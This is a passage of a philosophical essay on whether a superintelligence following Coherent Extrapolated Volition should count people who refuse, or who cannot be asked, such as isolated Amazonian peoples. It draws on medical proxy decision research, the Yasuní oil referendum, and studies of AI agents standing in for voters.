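If the machine treats Ruth's wish to be left out as one more preference to weigh with the rest, as an economist might suggest, her wish can be outweighed. If 60 percent of humanity strongly preferred a complete count, the machine might count her anyway, and her refusal would have achieved nothing. To honour it as a refusal, the machine has to treat it as a limit on what it may weigh. Somebody must decide that people are entitled to such a limit, since Ruth cannot secure it merely by wanting it.

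"Do not count me" is also a smaller demand than "do not affect me". Ruth may want both, but the second would restrict what the machine does to the world, including whether it releases mosquitoes that might reach her house. A person who holds out for a better offer is different from Ruth, because they would accept if the offer were good enough.

### Can a person exclude all her own desires?

CEV appears to offer Ruth a way out. Yudkowsky wants people's volitions "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and explains that a person's volition should include only the desires that person would want in it. Someone ashamed of his envy could keep it out. The machine would answer the question "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before it used Fred's volition to work out what sort of AI he would want.

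The wording does not limit how many desires a person may exclude, but Yudkowsky does not discuss someone who excludes everything. Ruth's wish that the machine use none of her desires (*R*) removes all her other desires. But *R* is a desire too. If it also removes itself, nothing keeps the others out, so they all return, including *R*, which removes them again, and the machine would repeat this cycle endlessly.

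Answering the two questions in order avoids the circularity. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the essay that the order of evaluation cannot be recursive, and the machine decides which desires to include before it works out what would satisfy them. It can therefore consult *R* at the first stage and count none of Ruth's wishes, including *R*, at the second. Her contribution is then empty, without contradiction.

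The clause covers desires Ruth *would* want included, but it is less clear whether this means Ruth as she is or a Ruth who knew more and had thought for longer. To consult the better-informed Ruth, the machine must model her, which the actual Ruth may have refused. If it found that the better-informed Ruth wanted to be counted, it would be claiming to follow Ruth's volition over her own protest, a claim Yudkowsky says nobody should believe from a politician.

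Taking Ruth at her word avoids this but risks honouring a mistake. She might have refused because she wrongly believed that the machine would keep a copy of her mind. But someone can tell her that it won't and ask again, whereas nobody can do this for isolated peoples without making contact. With refusers, conversation can replace much of the extrapolation that CEV calls for, and if Ruth has heard the facts and still refuses, there is much less excuse for modelling her mind.

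Yudkowsky provides for refusal by humanity as a whole. If the machine predicts that people would not want "a mere machine without an immortal soul" to predict them, he expects the attempt to fail early and harmlessly, though the machine has to predict people to discover this objection. If humanity's extrapolated volition rejects being put into effect, the system replaces itself with something people want or shuts down. Both provisions depend on what people in general would want, so one refuser, or a few million, could not trigger them.

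The programmers can withdraw more easily. Yudkowsky says they have no obligation to implement CEV if they don't want to be part of it, and that they can stop at any point until the machine is irrevocably running, though he doesn't allow them to direct what it does. Ruth asks for less, because she would not stop the machine for anyone else. The two cases aren't quite parallel, since the programmers withhold their labour while Ruth withholds information about herself, but it is hard to see why the people who build the machine should be freer to withdraw than the people it models.

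One reason might be Yudkowsky's distrust of rights that programmers write in at the start. A questioner in the essay wants individuals to have an inalienable right over themselves, whatever the majority thinks. Yudkowsky replies that this would fix the rules for how individuals interact before humanity had a chance to choose them, and any mistake would be permanent. His argument has less force against Ruth's exit, which wouldn't protect her from anything the machine does and so would settle very little about how people live together. But CEV lets humanity's volition rewrite the whole procedure, so a later majority could abolish the exit and count Ruth again even if she hadn't changed her mind.

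### Do refusers take the benefits and leave others the burden?

If the malaria release succeeds, Ruth's children will be safer too. Other people will have thought about the risks, given an answer, and agreed to share the blame if it went wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from a joint effort under shared rules owe the others a fair share in return, and on this view Ruth is free-riding.

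Ruth replies that she never asked for the scheme. Robert Nozick gave this reply its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns spending a day entertaining the street. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now they say it is your turn. Nozick thinks you owe them nothing, because people cannot create a debt by giving you something and then demanding something in return. A. John Simmons later distinguished accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. Ruth cannot avoid living in a world without malaria, so she receives that benefit whether or not she would have accepted it on these terms.

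The political philosopher George Klosko argues that the reply fails for goods that nearly everyone needs whatever else they want, such as defence against invasion. Freedom from malaria fits that description far better than music in the street does. If Klosko is right, Ruth may owe something even though she never asked for the benefit.

But it does not follow that she owes an answer to the machine's question. If someone avoids jury duty, another person has to serve instead, but nobody has to answer twice because Ruth leaves the count, and among 8 billion people her absence makes the decision no harder for anyone else. She could contribute in some other way, such as by paying taxes, as Jehovah's Witnesses do. She mainly leaves others with responsibility for the result. They might reasonably resent that, but they took it on by choosing to direct the machine, which Ruth thinks nobody should do.

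The objection would be stronger if refusal spread, since nobody could claim that a scheme almost everyone had left followed humanity's wishes. But people who refuse because they want no superintelligence built would be glad if everyone refused, so asking them "what if everyone did that?" would not embarrass them as it usually does a free-rider, whose advantage depends on other people doing their part.

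Some refusers have also given up the benefit. The Old Order Amish regard social insurance as a failure to trust God and care for one another. Since 1965, US law has let self-employed members stop paying Social Security taxes if they waive all the benefits, but their communities must support their own dependants. This arrangement is possible because the government can withhold benefits from individuals. Ruth might gladly give up her protection too, but the mosquitoes would protect her anyway.

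## Can other people speak for those who cannot be asked?

Many hospital patients are too ill to say what treatment they want, so a proxy, usually a close relative, has to decide for them. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that in American intensive care units, at least 70 percent of deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and only about 5 percent of patients can make that decision themselves. Medicine has rules for what a proxy should do, and researchers have measured how well proxies do it. Both can help us think about who, if anyone, could answer for an isolated people.

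### Two standards for a proxy

Under *substituted judgment*, the proxy tries to make the decision the patient would have made. If a woman would have refused dialysis, her son should refuse it for her, even if he wants her to have it and it would prolong her life. Under *best interests*, the proxy chooses whatever would do her the most good.

Many Western countries apply the standards in order. If the patient left written instructions, doctors follow them. If not, the proxy uses substituted judgment, and turns to best interests only when little is known about what the patient wanted. Isolated peoples have left no instructions about a superintelligence, and outsiders cannot infer from their silence what they would choose, so under these standards outsiders would have to decide what was in their best interests. The American missionaries who began forcing contact on the Waorani of Ecuador in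 the late 1950s presumably thought they were acting in the Waorani's best interests.

Proxies also drift from deciding by what the patient would want to deciding by what would be best for the patient. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of proxies, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers asked 26 experienced proxies about software that would predict what a patient wanted. Most liked the idea, but five would not use it because they decided by best interests, and a common view was that proxies should determine how the decision is made, rather than the patient's preferences.

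### How often relatives get it right

Researchers test proxies with imaginary cases because an unconscious patient cannot say whether her proxy chose correctly. For example, they ask a patient who can still answer whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if a stroke had left her in a coma, and separately ask her husband to predict her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were right 68 percent of the time, while tossing a coin would be right 50 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question.

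Proxies chosen by the patient were no better at predicting the patient's wishes than the next of kin the law would have appointed, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. A later review of studies on cognitive impairment, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71 percent, with a range of 33 to 100 percent. It also found some evidence that conversation helps, since proxies in one of its studies predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values.

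Relatives predicted patients' treatment choices no better than a crude rule did. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, based the rule on surveys of the American public. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. It did not take the patient's own values into account. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and relatives were right 78.4 percent of the time. Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

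An average can also hide the cases where a proxy matters most. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients considered whether they would take a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Their proxies predicted the answer with 96 percent accuracy, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so assuming that everyone did would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Of the five who would have refused it, only one had a proxy who predicted the refusal.

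Proxies seem to do well when a person wants what most people want. Isolated peoples may well want something else, so proxies may represent them poorly.

The hospital figures don't transfer to isolated peoples. The husbands and daughters in those studies had usually known the patient for years, whereas an isolated people's proxy may never have met them. If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, strangers are probably wrong more often. No one can measure how much more often, because checking a proxy's answer requires the person's own, and getting that from an isolated people would require contact. Researchers could ask proxies to predict the views of recently contacted people and then check, but contact would already have changed what those people knew and perhaps what they wanted.

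### Who might speak for an isolated people?

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward argues that representation can begin with a claim rather than an election. Someone tells an audience that they, or somebody else, stand for a group, and in doing so portrays that group. One of Saward's examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented many Africans who had no voice and admitted that they hadn't asked him to. Saward thinks the people concerned should judge such claims, so they must be able to hear and reject them. Isolated peoples can do neither. Even if a claim about them convinces a government or a donor, the peoples themselves have not accepted it.

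That leaves indirect ways to judge a would-be proxy, such as what it knows, what it gains, and who can dismiss it.

Contacted relatives know the most about isolated peoples. A UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples has suggested that states work with the organisations of contacted groups of the same people. The UN Human Rights Council's *Draft Guidelines on the Protection of Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation* (2009) call it essential to involve contacted peoples, who live next to isolated groups and are often related to them. The Waorani, for example, all lived without contact until the late 1950s and share a language and culture with the isolated Tagaeri and Taromenane. Juan Bay Guiyaca, president of the Waorani organisation NAWE, calls these two groups "our brothers in isolation" in a court filing.

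But relatives have interests of their own, and they can also be enemies. Waorani communities share the forest with isolated groups, so protecting it usually serves both, but some Waorani work for the oil industry. In 2013 Waorani men killed around 30 isolated people to avenge two elders whom the Taromenane had speared. The Tagaeri and Taromenane also have no way to replace NAWE's leaders, as Waorani communities can.

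Under the UN guidelines, relatives have a part in protecting an isolated people but cannot consent for it. They require a community to consent through representatives it has chosen, and consulting people it has not chosen does not satisfy its right to be consulted.

State agencies have satellites, field teams and the power to keep intruders out, but they answer to governments that may want the resources under the land. According to Inside Climate News' *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples' Rights Strikes at Oil Industry*, Ecuador quietly changed its official maps in 2013 so that isolated groups no longer appeared to travel through three oil fields in and around Yasuní National Park. It gave no justification, then announced it would open those fields to drilling. Voters can remove a government that does this, but only if they notice and care.

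Campaign groups such as Survival International gather testimony from many countries and don't sell oil. Their donors or trustees can dismiss them. But they need support, and a group that has argued for decades that isolated peoples should be left alone would find it awkward to report that one of those peoples might want something else.

In "Rethinking Representation" (2003), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge described a milder version of this arrangement, in which legislators speak for people outside their own districts. She called it *surrogate representation*. Barney Frank, a gay congressman from Massachusetts, felt responsible for gay and lesbian Americans everywhere. People in Texas could not vote him out, but they could write to him, send him money or tell him he was wrong, none of which an isolated people can do. Mansbridge judged surrogate representation by whether each group's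 interests and perspectives had a fair place in the legislature as a whole. By that test, several proxies who disagree would be better than one.

She had also argued, in 1999, that representatives most need to share a group's experience when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that the group has not yet worked out where it stands. An isolated people's interests concerning superintelligence fit that description rather well, so her argument favours relatives over campaigners as representatives.

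Judges usually gain nothing from the land, and neither party to a case can sack them. However, they learn only what the parties present, need someone else to file the case, and rely on governments to carry out their orders.

AI developers already use proxies, often for worse reasons than being unable to ask the people concerned. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, analysed 80 papers on projects that involved the public in designing AI, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. They found that teams short of time or money sometimes let other people, or algorithms, stand in for those whom the system would affect. Nobody can ask an isolated people, but a developer who already has proxies might also use them for the 2 billion people who are merely offline and could be asked.

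### The Yasuní referendum

In August 2023 Ecuador's voters decided a question that affected isolated peoples who could not vote. Since 2016 the country had been pumping oil from Block 43, which lies partly inside Yasuní National Park. The block is also called the ITT, after its Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini fields. The new maps no longer showed isolated groups in any of the three.

A citizens' collective called Yasunidos spent ten years trying to get a vote on whether the government should keep the crude oil of the ITT, or Block 43, underground indefinitely. In 2014, according to Primicias' *Yasunidos tuvo que esperar 10 años para celebrar su consulta popular*, the electoral council threw out more than 400,000 of the collective's 750,000 signatures. Five years later the council refused again, because the man who had filed the request for the collective had died. The Constitutional Court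 approved the question on 9 May 2023.

On 20 August, 5.2 million people (59 percent) voted yes and 3.6 million (41 percent) voted no. The state oil company, Petroecuador, had said that a yes would cost the country $13.8 billion over two decades, Daily Maverick reported. The block produced about 12 percent of Ecuador's oil.

But Primicias' *Dos provincias petroleras no apoyaron la consulta del Yasuní* reports that 58 percent voted no in Orellana, the province where the block lies. Petroecuador counted seven Indigenous communities near the block, one Waorani and six Kichwa, that lived from the oil business. Yet Pastaza, another province that contains part of the park, voted yes, and NAWE's vice president, Norma Nenquimo, had toured the country campaigning for a yes vote. People who lived nearby knew the forest, but some of them also earned wages from the oil.

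The question did not mention isolated peoples, and people could vote yes just for the sake of the climate, the wildlife or the Waorani. The Tagaeri and Taromenane would probably have wanted a yes too, since drilling brings strangers into their forest. But if one voter in eleven had switched sides, the same electorate would have approved the drilling, even though nothing about the isolated peoples had changed. Their own votes could not have affected the result, because the margin was 1.6 million and perhaps 10,000 people live in isolation in all the Americas.

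The Constitutional Court had given the government one year to close the block. In August 2024, as the deadline arrived, the government asked for at least another five years and five months, according to ABC News' *Ecuador's citizens voted to stop oil drilling in heart of Amazon*. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the government also cited the country's security crisis as a reason for delay, and that the block was still producing about 44,000 barrels a day in the first half of 2025. In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to honour the vote. Bay told Mongabay (2026) that the government had closed 10 of the block's 247 wells by May 2026. He also complained that the government's closure committee excluded the Waorani from any effective role.

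Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026) reports that under the government's latest plan, closing the wells would take until 2034. Silva's *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block* (2026) reports that a blown fuse triggered brief emergency shutdowns at 161 of them in September 2026. The government had closed about 10 wells in three years.

The electoral council pursued the campaign group Yasunidos over its campaign accounts, in which members say the discrepancy was 39 cents, and a court fined two members about $18,000 in total. Romero Páez's *Revés para Yasunidos en la Corte Constitucional* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the group said the Constitutional Court had not admitted its appeal and that the group would turn to international bodies. Waorani protesters had marched in Puyo on the vote's third anniversary, demanding that the government carry out the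 result. Amazon Watch's *Ecuador Announces Launch of New Oil Auction for End of 2026* (2026) reports that the government was by then planning to offer more oil areas to companies.

Ecuador's voters could speak for the isolated peoples but could not make the government act on the result. A superintelligence that followed directions would have closed the wells on time. It would also have carried out the opposite result just as promptly, so the choice of who speaks for these peoples would matter even more.

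### Speaking for someone who refuses

Ruth, the invented refuser who told the machine not to count her, can speak for herself. If a friend tells the machine that Ruth would like malaria to end, the friend may be right. But under substituted judgment, a proxy must choose as Ruth would, and she has chosen that nobody use her wishes in this decision, so the proxy has to leave her out. In Saward's terms, Ruth can also hear the claim that someone represents her and reject it, which an isolated people cannot do.

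Medicine has faced a similar case. In 1979 a Canadian doctor, David Shulman, treated Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car crash. She carried a card saying she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. Shulman gave her a transfusion, which may have saved her life, and continued when her daughter arrived and objected. Malette sued him and won $20,000, and an Ontario appeal court upheld the award in 1990. Shulman argued that she might have changed her mind, or might not have understood the danger when she signed the card, but the court said he had no evidence of either.

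Malette's daughter was a kind of proxy, but she didn't have to guess, because she was repeating a refusal her mother had already made. Someone could do the same for Ruth if the machine no longer responded to her. A refuser can also appoint a negotiator. A Haudenosaunee refuser might let her own nation's leaders negotiate with the machine's builders, so long as nobody adds her wishes to the count.

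The case is harder if Ruth is unconscious and the machine proposes something she had never imagined, such as altering people's memories. Her friends might be sure that she would have made an exception and voted against it. The machine would be sensible to listen to them, but they would need evidence about Ruth in particular. Knowing that most people would make the exception is not enough, because Ruth has already shown that she does not want what most people want.

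### Would human proxies approve the mosquitoes?

If the forecast is right, the mosquito release is in isolated peoples' best interests, because fewer of their children would die. Substituted judgment is of little use, because almost nothing is known about what they would choose. A hospital would therefore decide by best interests and go ahead. The UN guidelines weigh against the release, because they rank a people's choice of isolation above a government's efforts to keep that people healthy. Under the guidelines, governments should also prevent outsiders' actions from affecting isolated people, even by accident. The drafters were probably thinking of medical teams and loggers rather than mosquitoes, but the wording covers a deliberately released insect.

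A Waorani elder could tell the AI things that no ministry knows, perhaps how her family explained fevers before contact, or whether a sudden change in the insects would have frightened them. But she would also want the mosquitoes released for the sake of her own grandchildren. Most other people in malarial areas would want the release too, and a health ministry would save money on treatment. The voters in Yasuní gave up income when they voted yes, but people voting worldwide for the mosquitoes would give up little and might save their children. Even a huge majority would therefore be little evidence about the isolated peoples.

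A campaign group might object because approval would weaken the no-contact principle everywhere. A court might halt the release until scientists showed it was safe, and people elsewhere would die of malaria during the delay.

Because nearly all these proxies stand to gain from the release, their approval is weak evidence. An objection from relatives would be stronger evidence because it would go against their own interest. If Waorani communities that had lost children to malaria still said that their isolated relatives would not want the mosquitoes, the machine would have good reason to stop and find out why. The machine would learn something about the Waorani from their approval, but it would still not have the isolated peoples' consent.

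## Can an AI work out what they would want?

The people who might speak for an isolated people mostly know too little about it or have something to gain. Under CEV, the proxy is a superintelligence, which would have no personal interest in selling land or protecting grandchildren from malaria. It could also weigh far more evidence than a relative can. In hospital tests, relatives predicted patients' wishes correctly only about two thirds of the time. But the superintelligence would have to predict what people would want if they understood a subject their lives have not prepared them for. It may not have enough evidence to do that, and there may be no single right answer.

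### From a mind to a wish

Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as a procedure that uses knowledge about a person to predict what they would want. The knowledge might be a complete readout of the person's brain or only an approximate model of their mind. The machine adds facts the person doesn't know, such as which box holds a diamond, and then does "something complicated" to reach its best prediction. Yudkowsky admits that calling a procedure "extrapolation" doesn't guarantee that it finds what a person would want. Someone could give the same name to a program that simulates replacing a person with a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

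In answers to readers' questions, he says the machine would model each mind in enough detail to estimate how certain upgrades would change it. It might estimate what Fred would think if someone inserted new knowledge into his mind, if he thought for a year, or if he grew up for another fifty years. None of this would happen to the real Fred. Arbital adds better self-understanding and some extra self-control to the list of upgrades.

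In the diamond example, Fred is wrong about one fact. Yudkowsky then makes him a hunter-gatherer from the Islets of Langerhans, a fictional place jokingly named after cell clusters in the pancreas, where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence. The question is now what the code of a Friendly AI, one that does something good for humanity, should look like. To answer it, Fred would need to learn many subjects and skills, settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Yudkowsky thinks a successful crash course would take years. Chance events along the way would also affect the result, so different possible Freds would probably write different AIs.

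Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of these educated Freds, who had "rejected so many prevailing beliefs" of the Islets, but he does not answer. The answer matters because an isolated people is in Fred's position with respect to superintelligence.

### How far, how uncertain, how contradictory

Yudkowsky proposes three measures, distance, spread and muddle, for judging when an extrapolation is too unreliable to act on. He divides distance into grades, starting from "ground zero", which is Fred's actual decision. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance wish once somebody explained it. For a medium-distance wish, he would need a long education first, and then the wish would seem obvious in hindsight. Today's Fred could not understand a long-distance wish at all. Wanting box B is a short-distance wish, while a view about the code of a superintelligence is at least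 medium-distance for Fred and probably long-distance.

If the machine can predict only that Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, this uncertainty, or spread, could come from pure chance, from calculations too long to finish, or from missing facts. With isolated peoples, missing facts would cause much of the spread, and the machine could in principle reduce it by finding out more.

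Yudkowsky would call Fred's wishes about the boxes muddled if Fred refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B, and refused to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, but would be indignant to find box A empty.

Distance tends to increase spread. If the machine predicted each of ten steps in Fred's education with 90 percent confidence, and the steps were independent, its confidence in all ten would be only about 35 percent. Yudkowsky called the three measures ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more principled. He gave them no units or formula, so nobody can yet calculate how much a distant, uncertain wish should count.

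### Is the informed Fred still Fred?

To predict what Fred would want from a superintelligence, the AI has to imagine a version of him who understands computers, and probably also companies, governments and a world of 8 billion people. That version no longer lives the life of the man whose wishes the AI set out to count. If the real Fred wants to hunt where his father hunted and the informed Fred wants a laboratory, the AI has to decide whether the added knowledge corrected a mistake or made him a different person.

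*Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman 2015) sets out the philosopher L. A. Paul's terms for this. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences. Coming to understand the modern world would probably be both for Fred, whereas finding out which box holds the diamond is neither.

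This objection has limits. Since contact, Waorani leaders have filed court cases and campaigned in a referendum, and they are still Waorani. People can learn what a computer is and stay loyal to their relatives and their land. Still, a Waorani leader's view of life in isolation is shaped by having seen the alternative, and her isolated relatives might not accept her view as their own.

Yudkowsky answers that extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self". Fred's own standards should choose the direction of each step, so that the machine never simply replaces him with someone wiser. That seems right for the early steps, which Fred can judge, but by the time the lessons reach machine intelligence, the earlier ones have already changed the Fred who is judging.

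### There may be no single informed self

Philosophers faced this problem before anyone proposed building it into an AI. In trying to say what is good for a person, they saw that people can get what they want and be worse off. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. One popular solution is to ask what a fully informed version of her, called her *ideal adviser*, would want for her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called this approach unworkable.

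*Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author, applies Sobel's reasons to CEV. Sobel holds that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. To compare life in the forest with life in a city, Fred's adviser would therefore have to live one, forget it, live the other and then remember both. The Fred who remembered both might no longer see the forest as he did while living there, and the process might drive him mad.

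Sobel also points out that people's outlooks change over time. Fred at 20 and Fred at 50 would have different ideal advisers, and we have no way to decide which of them to believe. An adviser who had grown used to a near-perfect existence might even conclude that the ordinary Fred would be better off dead, much as someone might think they would be better off dead after severe brain damage.

The philosopher Connie Rosati criticized the idea of an ideal adviser in a 1995 article that Norlin (1995) reviewed. She argued that to understand every option, the adviser needs emotional capacities that the real person may lack, in which case the person has no reason to care what the adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Anyone able to appreciate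 two very different lives fully would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality left with which to prefer either. This is a serious worry for an isolated people, because an adviser equally at home in the forest and the city would have lost the attachment to the forest that made Fred's opinion worth asking for.

Defenders of extrapolation have decent replies. Norlin notes that Rosati never proves the adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only if the adviser knows everything about the options. They would not apply to an adviser who knew only what the real person was capable of knowing. The writer Gwern, who reconstructed Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, found that it relies on the premise that the adviser must never be wrong. Without that premise most of the difficulties shrink, since people make rough comparisons between lives all the time and manage. crazy88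 and the co-author point out that CEV only needs an estimate of Fred's values that is good enough to produce a decent world, not a definition of what is good for him.

Their essay also proposes a parliament to handle disagreement among the possible Freds. The machine would simulate many versions of Fred, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and appoint some of them to vote and make trades. No member needs to live several lives, so no one needs amnesia. A commenter objected that philosophers do not accept a parliament as the final answer to disagreements between people, and asked why it should settle disagreements within one person.

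Choosing the members is a bigger problem for isolated peoples. The essay concedes that if most of the lives open to someone would drive them insane, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be insane. Random selection would cause a similar problem for Fred even if none of his possible selves were insane. Most ways he could come to understand AI involve leaving the forest, or at least sustained contact, so a random parliament of informed Freds would consist mainly of men who no longer lived as he does.

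Yudkowsky addressed this problem in a comment on the essay. He says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he does not want that prediction to count as a reason to give it to him. He concludes that the machine should judge a possible future by the person's present values, and not simply adopt the desires the person would have in that future. This would protect Fred from being outvoted by versions of himself who had come to depend on towns and shops. But the machine would still have to apply Fred's present values to things he has never encountered, and Yudkowsky says his reply mostly moves Sobel's difficulty elsewhere rather than solving it.

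### The order of the lessons

The machine would also have to choose what to teach Fred first. Suppose he learns that outsiders can cure the fevers that killed two of his children, and then hears about the epidemics and massacres that followed contact with other peoples. He might see the killings as terrible failings in people who also have something wonderful to offer. If he learned the same facts in the opposite order, he might see the medicine as bait.

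The order of Fred's lessons matters because they change whom he trusts and what he cares about, and each change affects how he takes the next lesson. Ten topics can be taught in more than 3.6 million orders. If lessons changed only how likely he thought things were, order would make no difference, because Bayes' rule gives the same result whichever piece of evidence comes first.

Trying many orders and comparing the results would help. If Fred ended up wanting the same thing after nearly all of them, the worry would mostly disappear for that question. If his answer kept changing, the spread would be large, and Yudkowsky would want the machine to give the answer less weight. He would also let the machine try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement among people, though he warns against searching through many. Arbital discusses a person whose preferences among pizza toppings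 are circular, and who might ask for different things depending on how somebody explained this to them. It advises falling back on something simpler in such cases, such as letting them choose their own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

Which facts to tell Fred is as contentious as the order in which to tell them. Giving him all the information the machine has would avoid the appearance of selection, but some of the facts he would most want concern what outsiders will do next. The "full information" that Walker and Hill had in mind included a promise about what outsiders would do. A superintelligence could perhaps keep such a promise better than a government could. If so, its prediction of Fred's answer would depend partly on its own plans.

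### Wishes that need little extrapolation

An AI could work out some of Fred's wishes without anyone educating him for years. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but Yudkowsky points out that he would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, because it would kill him and everyone he knows.

The same goes for more ordinary dangers. When isolated people flee from loggers or put sharpened stakes along a path, that is good evidence that they don't want intruders to kill them or drive them out. They presumably also want their children to live, as nearly all people do. These are short-distance wishes with little spread, and the machine could be confident of them without a brain scan or an ideal adviser.

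Yudkowsky does not think an extrapolation always has to be detailed. If people want the machine to provide only emergency help, even "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might predict some of their wishes correctly. Preventing an AI from turning the world into paperclips would count as emergency help.

But almost everyone shares these wishes, so including isolated peoples adds little evidence for them. If 8 billion people do not want to die, an AI will learn this without consulting another 10,000. Isolated peoples' wishes would make the most difference where they might be unusual, for example on whether a forest should stay as it is when changing it would save lives, but an AI would also have to extrapolate furthest to work out those wishes.

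### How well do AI stand-ins do today?

Researchers have begun testing whether language models can predict what particular people would choose. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) created more than 50,000 artificial voters, each based on a real voter's survey answers. The data came from three American national elections and a 2023 vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents decided which local projects to fund. The researchers gave six language models facts such as a voter's age, education, political beliefs and attitudes to green projects, and told them to vote as that person. They then checked whether the model ranked pairs of options in the same order as the person had.

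The match was 84.5 percent in the American elections, where a coin toss between two candidates would score 50. In Aarau, where voters chose among many projects, it was 28 percent for a trial vote in a survey and under 6 percent for the real vote. The models are now badly out of date, and newer ones would probably do better. But an ordinary statistical program given the same facts scored slightly higher than the language models, which suggests that a lack of information was at least part of the problem. Withholding a voter's attitudes to the projects lowered the match by 18 percent, more than removing any other kind of information.

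The artificial voters' collective results were much closer to the real ones than their individual votes were. Under two counting rules designed to give each group of voters a fair share of the money, the projects the artificial voters chose matched the real result by about 70 percent on average. Errors about individuals presumably cancelled out. Yudkowsky hopes for the same effect in CEV, which has to predict what a population wants. He expects this to be easier than predicting what any one person wants, and imagines the machine being 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of humanity would agree on something.

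Such a forecast could be accurate for humanity as a whole and still be wrong about every isolated person. Misjudging all 10,000 of them would change the result by about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, which is too small to detect in a forecast with a margin of two points either way. Overall accuracy therefore would not show whether the AI had understood them.

Majumdar and colleagues found that AI stand-ins did more good for likely abstainers than for voters picked at random. But these likely abstainers had all voted in Aarau. The researchers classed them as people who might have stayed away because their survey answers suggested weak digital skills, little interest in politics or distrust of institutions. For each of them, the researchers had a profile and a real vote to check against, neither of which exists for an isolated person.

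Newer systems get their information by talking to the people they represent. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent interview a person, then argue on that person's behalf with other agents over how to divide a budget for AI safety. The 746 participants also tried discussing the budget themselves and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Participants preferred having an agent to relying on the single AI, but most preferred to speak for themselves. The agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between using the single AI and speaking for oneself, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The researchers recommend using the agents to amplify what people say and advise against replacing people with them.

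Satisfaction is not the same as accuracy, and this process also began with an interview. Anthis and colleagues' experiments with invented people are closer to the case of isolated peoples, and less encouraging. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the simulated people were so easily satisfied with the drafts that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. To get any lasting disagreement, the researchers had to change the task to dividing a fixed budget. So a simulated person's approval may be weak evidence about a plan when the simulation isn't based on a real person.

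In almost 6,000 further simulated discussions, an agent's influence depended on factors unrelated to what its person wanted. Agents got more of what they asked for when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later, and their influence also varied with which company's model they ran on. Fred could not complain about a weak agent or give it new instructions, as a represented person could.

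Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier findings which suggest that unusual views may be hard to preserve. Leading models reflect a fairly narrow set of human values, and agents assigned different political positions drift towards the model's own leanings as a debate goes on. CEV is supposed to model people as they would develop in one another's company, so if a superintelligence shared this weakness, the uncontacted people it simulated would gradually come to sound like everyone else. Nobody has measured how accurately any of these systems would represent an isolated people, and measuring it would require contact.

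### When the machine knows almost nothing

*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* is a mathematical model, not an experiment, but it gives a clear picture of what happens when data run out. In it, Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) suppose that an AI representative starts with an idea of what people in general want and adjusts it according to what the person reveals. On average, its guess is

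*w* × (what the person wants) + (1 − *w*) × (what people in general want)

where *w* runs from 0, when the person has revealed nothing, to 1, when they have revealed everything. At *w* = 0 the representative states the general view and the person has no influence on what it says.

Suppose that 95 percent of people want the malaria mosquitoes released, and that the machine has learned very little about an isolated people, so that *w* is 0.05. If only 20 percent of that people would support the release, the machine's average estimate would be 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 95, or about 91 percent. If all of them would support it, the estimate would be about 95 percent. The estimates for a people largely opposed to the release and one unanimously in favor would therefore differ by only about four points.

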